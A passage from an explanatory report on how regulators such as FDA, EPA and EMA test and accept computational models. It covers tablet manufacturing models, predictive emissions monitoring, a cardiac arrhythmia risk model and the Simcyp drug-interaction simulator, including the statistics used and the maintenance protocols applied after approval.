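Vertex wanted the change because the infrared model was a lot of work to keep up, whereas a scale needs only maintenance and a daily check against standard weights. The model's calibration samples covered 19 lots of the two drugs, many more lots of other ingredients, four production lines and three instruments. Whenever the company added a supplier or changed the process, it had to check whether the model still worked, and updating it could require a regulator's approval. The infrared instrument also reacted to differences in the material unrelated to the amount of drug.

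But a scale can't detect damp powder or uneven mixing. Vertex calculated the combined effect of extreme moisture and the largest allowed feeding errors, and found that the drug content stayed within 5% of the target in all but one case. For mixing, it presented laboratory results in which the drugs were evenly spread at each stage. In routine production, the calculation assumes that they still are. Regulators therefore accepted an assumption that the scale couldn't check. But in this process the portions stay apart until the tablet press, and the scale directly measures the fault that Vertex was most worried about. A residence time model has to predict how the material mixes, which is harder.

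### Models in approved applications

The count above of at least 15 approved applications from eight companies comes from a July 2026 review by Adam Fisher and colleagues at FDA. Eglovitch reports that eleven involved continuous manufacturing and four involved batch manufacturing. Some used residence time models to track variations in the feeders of a tablet line, and others used learned models to analyze Raman spectra from tanks of growing cells.

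FDA approved 12 of the 15 applications an average of 20.3 days before its goal date. The other three were late for reasons unrelated to the models. This is decent evidence that a process model doesn't have to delay an approval. It is much weaker evidence that models speed approvals up, since the companies that use them may also prepare the best applications. Most of the 15 also involve continuous manufacturing, and earlier research found that FDA approves such applications faster.

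Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official, told Eglovitch that companies have used models to trace material and decide what to divert in commercial production, but that 15 applications in 13 years is "still an outlier". It is also unclear from the count how many of the models were used without an accompanying physical measurement, which is the use FDA and the industry disagree about.

The review covers only approved applications, so it can't show how often models succeed. If FDA objected to a model and the company went back to ordinary tests to get approval, the application might not appear among the 15. Applications that companies withdrew and models that engineers abandoned before applying would also be missing.

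## When may a model replace an emissions instrument?

FDA won't rely on a process model alone to show that powder is evenly mixed. But another US regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lets some power plants and factories use a model to report their air pollution, with no permanent analyser in the stack. They must keep testing the model against real measurements for as long as they use it.

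The pollutant is usually nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form when fuel burns at high temperature and contribute to smog and acid rain. A plant normally measures them with a gas analyser that samples the exhaust continuously. A predictive emissions monitoring system instead estimates them from readings such as fuel flow, power output and exhaust temperature, most of which the plant already takes. Its main advantage is that it can cost less to install and run.

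Engineers can build such a model from the physics of combustion, fit it to data, or combine the two, but the labels for these types are unreliable. EPA calls one product, SmartCEM-75, a "statistical hybrid" in its approval letters for some plants and a neural network in a letter for another (EPA, 2015). Zheng, Palmer and Swanson (2015), who work for the vendor, explain in *Certification of a Statistical Hybrid Predictive Emission Monitoring System in the U.S.A* that "hybrid" means the model can still predict emissions when some inputs are missing. SmartCEM-75 works entirely from past readings, so it is a learned model, and the field tests described below are tests of learned models.

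EPA has two sets of rules for replacing an emissions instrument with a model. Performance Specification 16 covers plants that must stay below an emission limit. Subpart E of Part 75 covers plants in emissions trading programmes, where a company needs an allowance for each ton it emits. According to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), allowances keep a consistent value only if every plant measures its emissions accurately. Subpart E is therefore stricter.

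### The first test

Under EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017), the company first lists the model's inputs, normally at least three, and gives a minimum and maximum for each. These ranges form the "operating envelope", EPA's term for a validity domain. If development data don't support them, the model may be used only within the range the plant covers during the test. The company must also state the physical assumptions behind a physics-based model, or make a regression model's training data available. EPA doesn't mention hybrids here, but a company with one would presumably have to do both.

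The company then finishes all training and tests the model against a reference method at the stack. Testers measure the exhaust for at least 21 minutes per run and compare the average with the model's average for the same minutes. They do this at three loads: low (up to 50% of the maximum), high (at least 80%) and one in between. A model used only to report when a plant exceeds a threshold needs nine runs, three at each load. A model used to show continual compliance with a limit needs 27, nine at each load. The amount of evidence required therefore depends on the model's use, as it does for medicines.

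EPA combines the model's average error and its scatter into one figure, the relative accuracy:

RA = (|d| + |c|) / m, where c = t · s / √n

Here d is the average difference between the reference and the model, s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs, and m is the average reference measurement. The value of t comes from a table and is 2.306 for nine runs. The limits depend on the concentration in parts per million (ppm), and the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has the same ones:

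| Concentration | Limit |
|---|---|
| Above 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 10% or less |
| 10 to 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 20% or less |
| Below 10 ppm | Average difference of 2 ppm or less |

Suppose the reference method averages 50 ppm over nine runs, the model reads 3 ppm too low on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 ppm. Then c is 2.306 × 4 / 3 = 3.07, and the relative accuracy is (3 + 3.07) / 50 = 12%, which passes.

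Clean plants are an exception. If emissions average less than half the legal limit, the company divides the combined error by the limit instead of by the measured emissions. At a plant that emits 20 ppm against a limit of 50 ppm, a combined error of 6 ppm counts as 12%, not 30%. That makes sense for checking whether the plant obeys the limit, but it would be a poor way to check the plant's total emissions.

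### Bias, variance and correlation

A model used for continual compliance also has to go through three statistical tests.

The bias test uses the runs at middle load. If the model reads low by more than c, the company has to multiply the model's future predictions by a correction factor. In the example, the model reads 3 ppm low and c is 3.07, so it needs no correction. A model with the same average error but a smaller standard deviation of 2 ppm would have a c of 1.54 and need correction. More scatter makes the bias test easier to pass, although it also worsens relative accuracy.

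The second test, an F-test, rejects a model whose predictions vary significantly more than the reference measurements at any of the three loads. The third requires a correlation of at least 0.8 across all three loads together. EPA waives the correlation requirement in some cases, for instance if the plant's emissions can't vary enough for the test to work.

These tests can miss a model that responds too weakly. If real emissions alternate between 20 and 40 ppm and the model predicts 25 and 35, the averages agree and the correlation is 1. The model also passes the F-test, which only rejects models that vary too much. Running the accuracy test separately at each load should catch the problem if the 20 ppm readings all come from low load, since a prediction of 25 ppm is a quarter too high.

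### Three field comparisons

Zheng and colleagues report a certification under Performance Specification 16 at an 8-megawatt gas turbine with a heat-recovery boiler in Ohio. A testing company collected training data from 2 to 4 February 2015, then ran the 27 comparisons on 5 and 6 February. The worst relative accuracy for NOx was 12%, at low load, against a limit of 20%. The correlation was at least 0.96 where the correlation test applied.

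This shows that the model worked that week. It is weak evidence about July, because the model's data covered only winter weather, and air temperature and humidity affect how much NOx forms. EPA requires companies to assess seasonal effects, but it accepts extrapolation for conditions such as humidity that nobody can adjust during a test. The F-test was also easy to pass. With nine runs at each load, the model could have passed with a variance more than three times that of the reference.

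The eCFR's *Subpart E—Alternative Monitoring Systems* requires a much longer comparison. The company has to run the model alongside a certified analyser or reference method for 720 operating hours, the equivalent of 30 full days, and provide paired readings for at least 90% of them. The model has to pass the same three kinds of statistical test. The company also has to show that it can produce valid hourly figures for at least 95% of operating hours over a year.

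Great River Energy replaced an emissions instrument with a model at a 176-megawatt gas turbine in Cambridge, Minnesota. EPA's *Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring System Installed on Unit 2* (2009) gives the results in pounds of NOx per million British thermal units (a measure of the fuel's energy). Averaged over 720 hours, the model's readings differed from the analyser's by only 0.0002, with a correlation of 0.952. The published variances imply that a typical hourly error was about 0.010, nearly 50 times as large. Errors that cancel out matter little for emissions trading, which depends on totals, but they would matter more if the plant had to meet an hourly limit. During starts and shutdowns, the correlation fell to 0.854, not far above the required minimum.

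The third comparison covered eight 60-megawatt turbines at the T.H. Wharton plant in Houston. EPA's *Updated Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems* (2010) reports correlations of 0.936 to 0.999, each over 720 hours. With a correlation as high as 0.999, an assessor should check that the training data included no test hours, though EPA describes the training as coming first. The owner had also asked EPA to approve one monitoring system, based on a shared model, for a class of similar turbines. EPA refused that request but approved the eight individual models.

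The Wharton model for Unit 32 differed from the analyser by more than the bias test's margin but still passed, because it read high and EPA corrects only models that read low. This one-sided rule protects the public, since overreporting pollution mostly harms the owner.

### When a sensor fails or the plant leaves its range

An accurate model can still give a wrong answer if a thermometer it relies on breaks. EPA therefore requires companies to check every input at least daily, for example by comparing sensors with each other. Some systems replace a failed sensor's reading with an estimate, but the company needs EPA's approval to use the estimate.

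At Cambridge, EPA asked for a more demanding test. Engineers feed the model a set of recorded readings with a known result, then simulate the failure of one sensor and let the software fill in its value. They repeat this for each sensor. If the worst failure changes the predicted emissions by more than 10%, the system must sound an alarm whenever any sensor fails. Otherwise, they fail a second sensor as well to determine whether the alarm can be set to sound at two failures or three. They do all of this under at least four operating conditions. The test measures how much the model depends on each input, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

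Predictions made outside the tested range are also unacceptable as evidence of compliance. However, setting a minimum and maximum for each input doesn't exclude every untested combination. The Cambridge model's ranges include fuel flows up to 28,854 cubic feet a minute and exhaust temperatures down to 76°F. Full fuel flow with cold exhaust would fall inside both ranges but would almost certainly mean something was wrong. At Cambridge and Wharton, the software therefore must also reject combinations of critical inputs that don't resemble any in the training data. Performance Specification 16 doesn't require this, and it would be a useful addition.

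When bad inputs last long enough to invalidate an hour's data, the Cambridge plant must report its maximum potential emission rate, 0.315 pounds per million British thermal units, until it has valid data again. The owner then has to account for more pollution than the turbine probably produced, which is a good reason to repair sensors quickly.

### Repeat audits

Under Performance Specification 16, the company tests the model again every quarter. In three quarters, it compares the model with a portable analyser or reference method over at least three half-hour runs. In the fourth, it does a yearly test of at least nine runs with the reference method at the plant's normal load. If the model passes every test in its first year and the next yearly test, one mid-year check can replace the three quarterly ones until the model fails a test. EPA calls these checks audits, but the company arranges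 them, so they aren't necessarily independent.

Industry objected to several of these demands. EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) records complaints that the 10% accuracy limit was twice as strict as the one for analysers. EPA replied that the analysers' 20% limit dated from the 1970s, and that the overwhelming majority of installed models it had data on could meet 10%. It relaxed the limits for low concentrations, where errors in the reference method matter more. This is generous to very clean plants, because a permitted error of 2 ppm is 40% of a 5 ppm reading.

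Some commenters wanted to drop the quarterly audits, and one argued that the models were inherently reliable. EPA answered that it knew of no data showing that their accuracy lasts over long periods. EPA was right to keep the audits, since a model that is accurate in its first week may be inaccurate two years later, once a burner has worn. But it declined to require comparisons as long as those in Subpart E, because they would make the models too expensive to use for ordinary compliance.

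At Cambridge, audits take place every month in which the turbine runs for at least 56 hours, and each should cover different operating conditions from the last where practicable. Every operating day, the plant also reruns the model on an old set of inputs and checks that the output is the same as before. This verification can reveal a change in the software but not in the turbine.

The company has to repeat the full certification if the model fails an audit, or if a change such as turbine ageing, a new operating mode or different pollution controls could significantly alter emissions. It has 60 operating days or 180 calendar days to do this, whichever ends first. A new fuel needs its own accuracy test unless the model's training covered it. At Wharton, EPA had approved models for two turbines before the owner fitted the turbines with new low-NOx combustors. EPA then barred the use of those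 models under the new conditions until they passed again.

Retesting at Cambridge requires at least 30 runs at each of three loads. EPA chose 30 after field tests on two turbines, with 720 and 830 pairs of readings. It found that most of the 30-point subsets it examined passed the same combination of tests as the full data. That supports using shorter tests for recertification, though two turbines are a small sample.

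### Why EPA can accept a substitute

A model may replace an emissions instrument mainly because testers can bring a reference instrument to the stack at any time, set the plant to a chosen load, and see at once whether the model's prediction is right. These tests don't prevent the model from failing, but they give the company a regular way to find out when it does.

The task is also narrow, because the model produces one number for each pollutant and a gas turbine burning pipeline gas has a fairly well-known operating range. Even simple models can do well. *Indirect NOx Emission Monitoring in Natural Gas Fired Boilers* studied two 43-megawatt boilers and found that linear regression estimated emissions better than a neural network and two other nonlinear methods, with relative errors below 3%. An hour of wrong readings usually does little harm by itself, so EPA can tolerate some delay in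 finding an error. The arrangement is still in use. EPA's *Responses to 40 CFR Part 75 Petitions* (2025) lists changes to the Wharton approval in May 2025.

### What the audits can miss

Performance Specification 16 requires, at minimum, three quarterly audits of 90 minutes and a yearly test of nine 21-minute runs. Together these take less than eight hours, under 0.1% of the year for a plant that runs continuously.

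Suppose a burner wears in a way that raises NOx by 30% without changing the fuel flow or any other input to the model. The model's prediction stays the same, the sensors work, and the readings remain inside the envelope. If this happens the day after a quarterly audit, the plant could under-report its emissions for about three months, or six if it has earned the reduced schedule. A fault that appears only at low load could go undetected for longer, because the yearly test covers only the normal load.

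Smaller errors can persist despite the audits. A model that reads 9% low can pass every quarterly check, and Performance Specification 16 doesn't require the bias test to be repeated each year. The Cambridge terms are better here because the plant recalculates its bias correction after each full accuracy test.

Cambridge's terms are less strict about data recorded before a failed audit. When the model fails, the plant has to use substitute data from that hour onwards, but it doesn't have to correct the hours since the last successful audit. Requiring that correction would be harder on the owner, who may not know when the fault began, but it would give the owner a reason to test more often.

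## How have regulators tested models of a drug in the body?

Regulators have to test a model of the human body that predicts whether a drug might stop someone's heart on drugs whose effects doctors already know, because nobody can check it on demand, as testers can with an emissions model. They then have to decide how far the results apply to a new drug.

Regulators have publicly tested two models of a drug in the body. One simulates a heart cell and sorts drugs by their risk of causing a dangerous arrhythmia. The other predicts how much one drug raises the level of another in the blood.

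### A heart cell and two thresholds

Some drugs cause torsade de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Researchers linked it to drugs that block the hERG channel, a pore through which potassium leaves a heart cell as the cell recovers from a beat. Blocking the channel delays this recovery, which lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram. Under two ICH guidelines from 2005, S7B and E14, companies therefore test for hERG block and a longer QT interval. These tests identify the dangerous drugs but also flag many harmless ones. According to *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018), companies have dropped many drugs that may have carried no real risk.

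A drug can block hERG and still be fairly safe if it also blocks currents that flow into the cell, because the two effects partly cancel out. The Comprehensive In Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), an international project, measures a drug's effect on several currents and uses a mechanistic model of a heart cell to calculate the combined effect.

The model needs laboratory data on four currents: the hERG potassium current, the peak and late sodium currents, and a calcium current. For the last three, a standard curve gives the fraction of the current that the drug blocks:

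block = Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + Kⁿ)

Here C is the drug's concentration, K is the concentration that blocks half the current, and n sets how steep the curve is. The hERG current needs five constants, because how a drug binds to that channel over time also matters.

The equations then simulate a heartbeat and add up the net electric charge that the main currents carry across the cell's membrane. The "torsade metric score" is the average of this charge at one to four times the highest concentration of free drug expected in a patient's blood. A lower score means more danger. A fitted classifier, an ordinal logistic regression, sets two thresholds on the score. Drugs that score above 0.0689 are low-risk, those below 0.0579 are high-risk, and the rest are intermediate.

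In this hybrid, the learned part acts on the output of the equations. It consists of two thresholds on a single score, so it can't do much to override the physics, which makes the model easier to judge than most.

### Sixteen drugs the model had not seen

A panel of cardiologists and electrophysiologists sorted 28 drugs into the three risk categories using public data and their own judgement. The project used 12 of them to adjust the model, choose the score and set the thresholds. It then froze all three, wrote down how well the model had to perform, and tested it on the other 16.

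Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at FDA, ran the test on two sets of laboratory data. In one, technicians measured all the currents by hand. The other combined the same hand-measured hERG data with automated measurements of the other three currents, and had its own thresholds. (The paper calls this second set "hybrid", which refers to the laboratory methods and not to the model.)

| Measure | Manual data | Mixed data |
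|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a high- or intermediate-risk drug as more dangerous than a low-risk one | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Chance of ranking a high-risk drug as more dangerous than any other | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Mean classification error (zero is perfect) | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The model met every minimum that the project had set, though two of its ten classification results were only "minimally acceptable".

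Freezing the model first makes this a much better test than most published ones, but 16 drugs is still very few. Even a perfect result on 16 independent tests would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 17%, and the panel picked these drugs deliberately. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1973 to 0.1975 for the first classification error, which is too narrow to include the uncertainty from testing only 16 drugs.

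One of the likelihood ratios shows the same problem. With the manual data, a drug of high or intermediate risk was 4.5 times as likely as a low-risk drug to be put in the riskier group. That figure corresponds to ten of the 11 high- or intermediate-risk drugs and one of the five low-risk drugs being put there. With the mixed data, no low-risk drug was put there, so the formula divided by almost zero and gave a ratio of about 800,000. If a sixth low-risk drug had been tested and put in the riskier group, the ratio would have been about 5.

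With the manual data, the model rated metoprolol, a low-risk heart drug, as intermediate. With the mixed data, it got metoprolol right but misjudged disopyramide and domperidone. The heart-cell equations and the hERG data were the same both times, but the laboratory measurements of the other currents differed. For 25 of the 28 drugs, the manual method found a weaker effect on the late sodium current. The laboratories had used different chemicals to enhance that current, and Li and colleagues also suspect poor quality control. Separate thresholds for each data set can correct for a shift that affects every drug equally, but not for one that affects some drugs more than others.

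It is less clear whether the heart-cell equations are worth including. Li and colleagues compared the score with alternatives on all 28 drugs, leaving out one drug at a time. With manual data, the score's classification error was 0.16, against 0.31 for a simpler measure, the time the simulated cell takes to complete 90% of its recovery. But the project had chosen the score using 12 of those 28 drugs, which biases the comparison in its favour. With the mixed data, the simpler measure was better at identifying the high-risk drugs (0.975, against 0.919 for the score).

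Some researchers would do without the simulated cell. Li and colleagues found that statistical formulas using only how strongly a drug blocks each ion channel did worse than their score, but *Usefulness of Bnet, a Simple Linear Metric in Discerning Torsades De Pointes* argues for one such formula on the same 28 drugs. The argument for keeping the cell's equations, as *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Ventricular Myocyte Model-Derived Metrics for Proarrhythmic Risk Assessment* describes it, is that they turn raw measurements into better inputs for a simple classifier. With so few drugs of known risk, a small difference in accuracy can't show which approach is better.

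### What the ICH accepts such models for

The ICH approved a set of questions and answers on these models in February 2022, and EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022) brought them into effect in the EU that August. They don't endorse a particular model. They set principles for any model that predicts arrhythmia, whether it uses equations, cells or animals:

- The developer defines what the model predicts and for which kinds of drug.
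- The algorithm is fully public, so that others can repeat the development and the test.
- The plan and pass marks come first, and no drug appears in both training and test sets.
- The developer explains how the inputs relate to the cause of the arrhythmia.
- Uncertainty in the laboratory data carries through to the predicted risk.

These principles closely follow what CiPA did. Requiring the algorithm to be public is much stricter than EMA's approach to factory models, where companies generally keep their algorithms private.

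Under the 2022 text, a company may use a qualified model as evidence alongside all the relevant laboratory, animal and clinical data. The model is an optional follow-up, useful mainly when the standard tests have already found a possible problem. A laboratory using somebody else's qualified model must first calibrate it on some of the original reference drugs, and must run control drugs when it produces data for a submission. The metoprolol result shows why these steps are necessary.

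The ICH went further in a revision it approved in August 2026, which FDA issued in October as *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026). A new answer lets an alternative method, including a computer model, replace the hERG test or the animal QT study as a core part of the assessment, if someone has qualified it for that purpose. CiPA's model could hardly replace the hERG test, since hERG measurements are among its inputs. It might in principle replace the animal study, but that would need new evidence, because the 2018 test covered the model's predictions of arrhythmia, not of the QT interval.

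### How a model predicts drug levels

A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model represents the body as a set of organs joined by blood flow. For each organ, equations track how much drug arrives, leaves and breaks down. A common formula for the liver, the "well-stirred" model, is

clearance = Q · u · c / (Q + u · c)

where Q is the liver's blood flow, u is the fraction of the drug not bound to proteins, and c is how fast the liver's enzymes could break down unbound drug if blood flow were no limit. Blood flows and enzyme amounts come from studies of human physiology, so they are the same for every drug. Other constants, such as u and c, belong to the drug.

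Developers first estimate the drug's constants from laboratory experiments on its solubility, binding and breakdown. Using only these estimates, they simulate a clinical trial and compare the predicted blood levels with the measured ones. If they disagree, developers adjust some of the constants to fit the measurements. Data from injected doses, if they exist, are best for the first round because they show how the drug spreads through the body and leaves it, without the added effect of absorption from the gut.

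Companies often use these models for drug interactions. Many medicines leave the body with the help of liver enzymes called CYPs. If a second medicine blocks the enzyme, the first one builds up. In simplified form, total exposure to the first drug rises by the ratio

R = 1 / ( f / (1 + I/K) + 1 − f )

Here f is the share of the drug that the blocked enzyme normally removes, I is the inhibitor's concentration, and K is its inhibition constant, the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity.

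Suppose laboratory data suggest that f is 0.9. An inhibitor strong enough to shut the enzyme down completely should then raise exposure tenfold. In a trial, exposure rises only fivefold, so the developers change f to 0.8. For a weaker inhibitor with I equal to K, this moves the prediction from 1.82 to 1.67. The error that doubled the prediction for the strong inhibitor changes the prediction for the weak one by only 9%. It would be reckless to predict the strong inhibitor's effect from a trial of the weak one, because that trial could easily fail to distinguish 1.67 from 1.82, which would leave the strong inhibitor's effect anywhere between fivefold and tenfold.

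### What EMA qualified

Simcyp is a commercial PBPK platform from Certara. EMA's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator*, adopted in July 2025, allows companies to rely on version 19 for three purposes, which follow the logic of the example above. In the first, a company has already tested its new drug with a strong inhibitor, and the model predicts the effect of moderate and weak ones. In the other two, the new drug is itself the inhibitor. The company has tested it with a drug that is very sensitive to inhibition of the enzyme, and the model predicts its effect on other drugs. One of these uses covers competitive inhibitors, which occupy the enzyme temporarily, and the other covers mechanism-based inhibitors, which disable it until the body makes more.

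All three uses require at least one real interaction trial, so simulations can replace only the later studies. With that limit, Certara's advertised claim that simulations can replace clinical interaction studies in these scenarios is fair.

The developers may adjust the drug's constants if the simulated interaction differs from the trial by more than a factor of 1.25, but EMA sensibly limits these adjustments. A mechanism-based inhibitor has two constants, and a company that wants to adjust both should have data from several dosing schedules. As in the glucose problem, one kind of measurement can't determine two unknowns.

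The evidence came from 246 published trials of 124 drug pairs. Certara removed any trial its developers had used to adjust the constants for an interaction.

| Enzyme | Trials of competitive inhibition | Trials of mechanism-based inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| CYP1A2 | 42 | 0 |
| CYP2C8 | 7 | 10 |
| CYP2C9 | 19 | 3 |
| CYP2C19 | 15 | 13 |
| CYP2D6 | 34 | 10 |
| CYP3A4/5 | 64 | 29 |

The qualification covers both kinds of inhibition for all six rows, including the one with no trials. EMA assumes that results for one enzyme are evidence about the others, because the equations treat them all alike. This assumption is plausible, and mechanistic models are supposed to permit such inferences, but it doesn't test the model for CYP1A2. EMA advises extra caution where there are few data.

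Another gap, which EMA doesn't discuss, is that Certara looked only for trials in which exposure had risen by more than 20%. A trial that found no interaction where the model had predicted a modest one would not have qualified, so the results may understate how often the model produces false positives. This matters most for weak inhibitors, whose effects start at a 25% rise in exposure.

### From a pass rate to a range

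Certara first proposed judging the model by the share of its predictions that fell within a set factor of the observed result. For competitive inhibition, 98% of the predicted exposure ratios were within a factor of two and 73% were within a factor of 1.25.

The factor-of-two criterion is very lenient for small effects. If a drug actually raises exposure 1.5-fold, any predicted ratio from 0.75 to 3 passes, including a prediction of no interaction. EMA's reviewers objected instead that the pass rate gives a small, imprecise trial the same weight as a large one. They suggested a Bayesian meta-analysis, a statistical model that gives more precise trials more weight, and ran versions of it themselves.

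The final analysis used 220 trials. For competitive inhibition, Simcyp's predictions were 5.8% too high on average, with a typical scatter of 18%. For mechanism-based inhibition, they were 4.2% too high, with a scatter of 25%.

An assessor can use these figures, but not a pass rate, to decide whether a prediction is good enough. Suppose Simcyp predicts that average exposure will rise 1.5-fold, and the drug is safe up to a twofold rise. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true average exceeds the limit is roughly 3% for competitive inhibition and 9% for mechanism-based inhibition. With a 5% cut-off, which EMA offers as an example, the prediction would be good enough for competitive inhibition but not for mechanism-based inhibition.

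The calculation concerns the average person, and EMA left variation between people out of the qualification. Simcyp seems to underestimate that variation by a factor of about two, but the interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5, so the trials leave the figure very uncertain. Exposure could triple in some patients even if the average rise is 1.5-fold, and an assessor has to judge that risk by other means.

The opinion covers only healthy white adults and, for predictions of drug levels after a dose by mouth, only those who have not eaten. It excludes drugs that speed up enzymes, and interactions involving the proteins that carry drugs across cell membranes. Certara had included some of these complicated cases but removed them after EMA's comments. EMA also barred companies from using the qualification for those cases, which makes dropping them partway through the test less suspicious than it would normally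 be. EMA didn't check the software's code as part of the procedure, so the opinion is evidence of validation but not of verification.

### What regulators still find hard

EMA and the national agencies held a workshop on mechanistic models in October 2025. Participants disagreed about identifiability, the property that the glucose model's constants lacked (EMA, 2026). Some wanted developers to analyse it before fitting a model. Others replied that such a rule would stifle innovation, especially in quantitative systems pharmacology (QSP), which models how a drug changes the course of a disease and can involve thousands of constants.

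The emerging compromise was that developers need not make every constant identifiable, but should disclose which ones aren't and how that affects the predictions. This is a good rule, but it only works if developers have checked which constants are identifiable, so the people who wanted that analysis done first have a reasonable argument.

A research consortium reviewed EMA's public assessment reports and scientific advice letters and found that 65% of the procedures involving mechanistic models dealt with uncertainty only briefly. Participants also worried about patients, because illness can change enzyme activity and most interaction trials use healthy volunteers.

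QSP models are the hardest to fit into the system because developers usually build each one for a particular disease and question, whereas EMA's qualification procedure is meant for tools that work for many drugs. One suggestion was to qualify parts of a model separately. That would save some work, but as with any hybrid, the combined model can still be wrong even if each part is sound. FDA received fewer than five submissions with QSP models in 2013 and more than 80 in 2023. It recently drafted guidance on using them to choose the first dose given to humans, and RAPS's *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach* reports that companies asked for more clarity.

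Machine learning inside these models is further behind, though researchers are trying it. *Machine learning approach to evaluate TdP risk of drugs*, from 2023, combines a learned classifier with a heart-cell model that allows for differences between people. For models of drug levels, companies have asked EMA to clarify whether its planned guideline will cover AI models and PBPK models that use machine learning to screen many compounds quickly, according to Musuamba Tshinanu's *Guideline on assessment and reporting of mechanistic models*. The workshop report doesn't mention any such model that a regulator has accepted. A regulator may have accepted one in a single drug's application without this becoming public, because agencies publish little about how they assess models, and workshop participants wanted EMA to publish more.

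EMA's guideline on model-informed drug development is running late. *EMA proposes new guideline on model-informed drug development* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that EMA planned to complete a draft in 2026. The proposal drew 172 comments from ten stakeholders. EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) schedules work on the guideline and on new PBPK guidance to start in 2026, and postpones questions and answers on cardiac risk models. In July 2026, EMA's page for the guideline still showed no draft, and none seems to have appeared since.

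### Qualifying a tool or reviewing one use of it

Companies submit most models only as part of the application for one drug, without putting them through qualification. Under M15, assessors judge the model against the risk of the decision it supports. This approach lets them consider everything known about the drug, and it works for a model that nobody will use again. EMA describes it as fit for purpose but laborious, and not always consistent between applications.

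Qualification means that the work shared across applications is done in advance. A company that uses Simcyp version 19 within its scope can cite the 220 trials instead of arguing afresh that the platform predicts interactions well. No single applicant could have assembled that much evidence from its own drug. The company still has to show that its case falls within the scope and that the constants for its new drug are right. Mistakes are most likely in those constants, because they change from one application to the next.

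Reuse also makes a missed flaw more serious, because it can affect many drugs instead of one company's. If assessors miss a flaw in a qualified platform, every later application may repeat it, and each new assessor has less reason to look for it. That is a good argument for qualifying narrow uses, as EMA did. EFSPI (2026), the European federation of drug-industry statisticians, records the same limit for statistical methods, where an EMA opinion covers a specific context of use and not the principle of a new method.

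Some workshop participants doubted that developers get enough in return. The process took two and a half years for Simcyp. Another simulator, which models the immune system's response to tuberculosis, went through EMA's advice procedure from 2021 to 2024 and received a letter of support rather than a qualification. Industry groups can also publish their own tests of a platform, but EMA warns that this doesn't automatically lead to qualification.

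By the end of the long procedure, Certara had moved on to newer versions, but EMA's opinion covers only version 19. Jamei, Brochot and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cross-Version Simcyp Simulator Prediction Performance Using a Bioequivalence Framework*, report that versions 20 to 24 predict the same set of interactions equivalently. They work for Certara, but an outsider with the software could repeat the comparison. EMA says that a newer version doesn't automatically inherit the qualification, and that a company using one may have to update the uncertainty analysis. At the time of the workshop, the agency had no general policy on how a qualification should pass from one version of a program to the next.

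## What happens when a model changes after approval?

Certara can leave version 19 of Simcyp exactly as it was when EMA qualified it. A drug company can also leave its software unchanged, but its factory will still change as suppliers change and mixer blades wear down. Its engineers will also collect data that would improve the model. A company that wants to use a model in production therefore has to plan how it will detect a drop in the model's accuracy and which changes it may make without asking the regulator first.

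### EMA's maintenance protocol

For a medium- or high-risk model, EMA wants this plan in the dossier as a "model maintenance protocol". Low-risk models don't need one in the dossier. The left column of this table lists what EMA asks for, and the right column gives an invented example for a residence time model used to decide which tablets a production line rejects.

| What the protocol covers | What a company might write |
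|---|---|
| Foreseen changes, sorted by importance | The factory may refit the curve for a new supplier's powder. A different type of blender needs the regulator's approval. |
| Monitoring | Compare predictions with laboratory results for ten tablets from every batch. |
| Triggers for an update | An average error above 2% in three batches running, or any tablet outside its limits. |
| Acceptance criteria after a change | An error of no more than 3% in new tests with a deliberate change in the feed. |
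| What follows a failure | Stop using the model and test the tablets in the laboratory until a corrected version passes. |

EMA's examples of triggers for a model update include an alarm, a test result outside its limits, and a fixed interval of ten operating hours. The fixed interval carries an extra risk because it updates the model whether or not anything is wrong. If a sensor has begun to read low, a model that is refitted to its readings every ten hours will incorporate the error.

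The protocol works alongside the model's approved scope, which includes its acceptance criteria and validity domain. The company handles changes inside that scope through the factory's quality system, which is its own set of procedures for approving and recording changes. It could therefore usually retrain a neural network on new batches made under familiar conditions without applying to the regulator. It would have to apply before relaxing the error limit or running the line faster than the validity domain allows. It must also notify the regulator if it departs from the protocol.

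Retraining can change every weight in a network while the model stays within its scope. This is acceptable if the criteria test everything the factory uses the model for. When the glucose model is retrained, someone who checks only biomass won't see a change in the yield, so a protocol with only a biomass criterion could miss a change that made the model worse.

Under FDA's draft guidance on AI models, a company generally keeps its detailed maintenance plan at the factory and includes only a summary in the application. FDA might therefore not see the details until an inspection, whereas an EMA assessor can object to a weak trigger before approval. Neither agency sets a timetable for comparing the model with reference measurements, although EPA sets one for emissions models.

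### An alarm for unfamiliar inputs

A company can also check whether the model's inputs still resemble the data its developers used. O'Connor and colleagues mention one measure for this, Hotelling's T-squared.

An infrared instrument measures a tablet at hundreds of wavelengths, and many of those readings rise and fall together. Software condenses them into a few scores, each of which shows how far the tablet is from the average along one pattern of variation. In the training data, the scores are uncorrelated. The software squares each new score t, divides it by that score's variance s² in the training data, and adds up the results:

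T² = t₁²/s₁² + t₂²/s₂² + …

With scores of 3 and 1 and variances of 1 and 0.5, T² is 9/1 + 1/0.5 = 11. If the scores follow bell curves and the training set is large, T² stays below 5.99 for 95% of normal readings with two scores, so 11 sets off the alarm. A normal reading would reach 11 about once in 245 times. With just 20 training samples, the company estimates the variances less precisely, and the limit rises to about 7.9.

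A 95% limit also produces a false alarm for one normal reading in twenty. At one reading a minute, that means about 30 false alarms in a ten-hour run, and operators would soon ignore them. A factory can set a stricter limit or wait for several high readings in a row.

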